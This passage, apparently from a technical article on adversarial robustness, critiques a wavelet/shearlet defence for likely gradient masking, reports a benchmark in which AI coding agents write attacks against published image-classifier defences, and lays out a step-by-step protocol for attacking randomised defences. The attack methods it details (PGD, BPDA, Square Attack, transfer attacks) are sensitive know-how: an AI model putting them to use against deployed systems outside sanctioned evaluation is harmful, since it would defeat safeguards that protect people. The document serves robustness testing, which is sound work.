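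| ResNet-50 | Shearlets, 26 | 30.7% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 35.6% | 34.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Shearlets, 55 | 27.4% | 51.7% | 42.0% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Swin, adversarially trained | None | 59.6% | 59.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

The clearest warning sign of hidden gradients is accuracy that falls little as the attack budget grows. At budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, WideResNet-101 scores 37.0%, 37.2% and 37.3% under transfer attacks, and 58.0%, 57.1% and 51.1% under Square Attack. The adversarially trained network loses nearly all its accuracy over the same range.

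Given how the defence works, accuracy should drop as the perturbation grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the wavelet transform roughly preserves lengths, a noise-like perturbation has coefficients of typical size 0.03 at 8/255 and 0.125 at 32/255. The threshold for WideResNet-101 is 0.07, so it should delete nearly all the coefficients of the smaller perturbation but fewer than half of those of the larger one. The most likely explanation for the flat accuracy is that the attack didn't account for the defence and used the extra budget to fool the undefended network more thoroughly.

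Peck and Goossens also acknowledge that their results could indicate gradient masking, because the transfer attack does much more damage than Square Attack, which queries the defended system directly. They conclude instead that Square Attack is the weaker attack. Their data support this, because the two attacks show a gap of 24 to 43 points at 8/255 on the four adversarially trained networks in the comparison, which have no preprocessing. The random mask also adds noise to the scores that Square Attack compares. But if Square Attack is weak, high accuracy under it is poor evidence of robustness.

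WideResNet-101 and ResNet-50 do about equally well on clean images and under transfer attacks, but oddly they differ by 23 points under the white-box attack. Peck and Goossens say that convolutional networks do better than transformers with their defence, which fits the transfer results. Under the white-box attack, however, the two networks using wavelets score higher (53% and 43%) than the two using shearlets (31% and 27%). Gradients may pass less well through the wavelet version, but four networks are too few to establish this, and the settings differ in other ways.

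The white-box attack was the randomised version of AutoAttack, which averages over draws. Peck and Goossens also tested their defence on adversarially trained networks, as recommended, and found that it raised accuracy at 4/255 by 1 to 7 points. However, they made the adversarial examples on the networks without the defence, so this check used only an oblivious attack. When Räber and colleagues put a codec in front of robust networks and attacked the combination, accuracy fell.

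Several inexpensive tests are missing:

- A white-box attack at budgets above 4/255. This would show whether accuracy falls as it should.
- A transfer attack at 4/255. Peck and Goossens ran such attacks while choosing their settings, but their table of results starts at 8/255. If accuracy at 4/255 were also about 37%, a black-box attack would be beating the white-box one by 16 points.
- BPDA with the identity, which did more damage than the exact derivative in Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' tests of a similar defence.
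- An attack on a fixed, known mask, and one with more draws and steps.

The sample was also small. The published margins of error imply that the white-box test used only about 200 to 400 images per network.

No one seems to have independently re-tested the defence. Until someone does, the 53.5% is best read as an upper bound that a better attack would probably lower. It is hard to guess by how much, since the reported attack was reasonable and the mask adds real randomness.

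### Can AI agents run adaptive attacks?

Re-tests are rare partly because they take expert time. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to be designed for a specific defence. That was true of fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but an AI agent that reads a defence's code, writes an attack and revises it might be able to automate this work.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run with a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. These papers include BaRT and thermometer encoding but not the robust width defence. The team also added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

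The agent receives the code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images, and it may also get the paper. It has to return altered versions of all 1,000 images, within a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy, so nobody has to judge the attack itself.

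General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team split the work into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first round, and the table shows how many of the 51 real implementations it got through each stage.

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Take one useful gradient step | 13 |
| Run a successful iterative attack | 11 |

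The agents were weakest at dealing with gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the pixel values, which gives an attack no useful direction. When the gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the right fix. The accuracy of the multi-resolution defence, which human researchers broke in 2024, fell only from 85.2% to 83.7%. All the models also failed against the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that it does not have. The complete logs are public, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

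A few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, published updated scores.

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The score for real code cannot reach 100% because several of the 51 implementations use adversarial training, and their robustness is largely genuine. TRADES, for example, still had 57.2% accuracy after the best agent's attack, compared with 85.4% on clean images.

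*Auto-ART* (2026) still cites a four- to sixfold gap between agents' scores on exercises and on real code. That matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, but the gap was already below threefold for Opus 4, and these models are now well over a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. Current agents would probably score higher on image defences too.

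The first round cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer can easily afford to have an agent attack a defence before publishing it. If the agent succeeds, the defence isn't robust, but a failed attack is little evidence of robustness because agents have tended to fail exactly where gradient masking is the problem.

### A protocol, from cheap to expensive

The following steps suit a random projection or a recovery defence. The costs assume 1,000 test images.

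1. **Set up the scoring.** Save every attacked image and score it with a separate script that checks the budget and uses fresh random draws. Use this script in all later steps.
2. **Reuse old adversarial examples.** Take them from the undefended network, from a network retrained without the projection, and from an adversarially trained one. If a later white-box attack does less damage than these at the same budget, it isn't working.
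3. **Check the gradient.** Fix one random draw, move a few images a short way along the gradient, and see whether the loss changes as predicted. Repeat with longer moves, which can reveal a trend that rounding or thresholding hides.
4. **Attack the fixed draw.** Run PGD with one step and with 100 steps, at budgets from 1/255 up to 128/255. Each 100-step run takes 100,000 gradient computations. Accuracy should fall steadily, to chance or below at the largest budget.
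5. **Plant an adversarial example.** Use the test of Zimmermann and colleagues, with the same attack as in step 4.
6. **Restore the randomness.** Average over 20 draws for 100 steps, which takes two million gradient computations. Try the exact gradient, the identity and a smoothed threshold. Then double the draws and the steps until accuracy stops falling.
7. **Attack without gradients.** Run Square Attack on scores averaged over several draws. With 10,000 queries per image and 20 draws per query, this takes up to 200 million classifications.
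8. **Design an attack for this defence.** For sparse recovery, search among the coefficients that the image already uses. Give the code to an agent and to researchers who did not build the defence.

Results for a randomised defence should include accuracy for one try, for several tries and for a majority vote, and the number of draws used for each figure.
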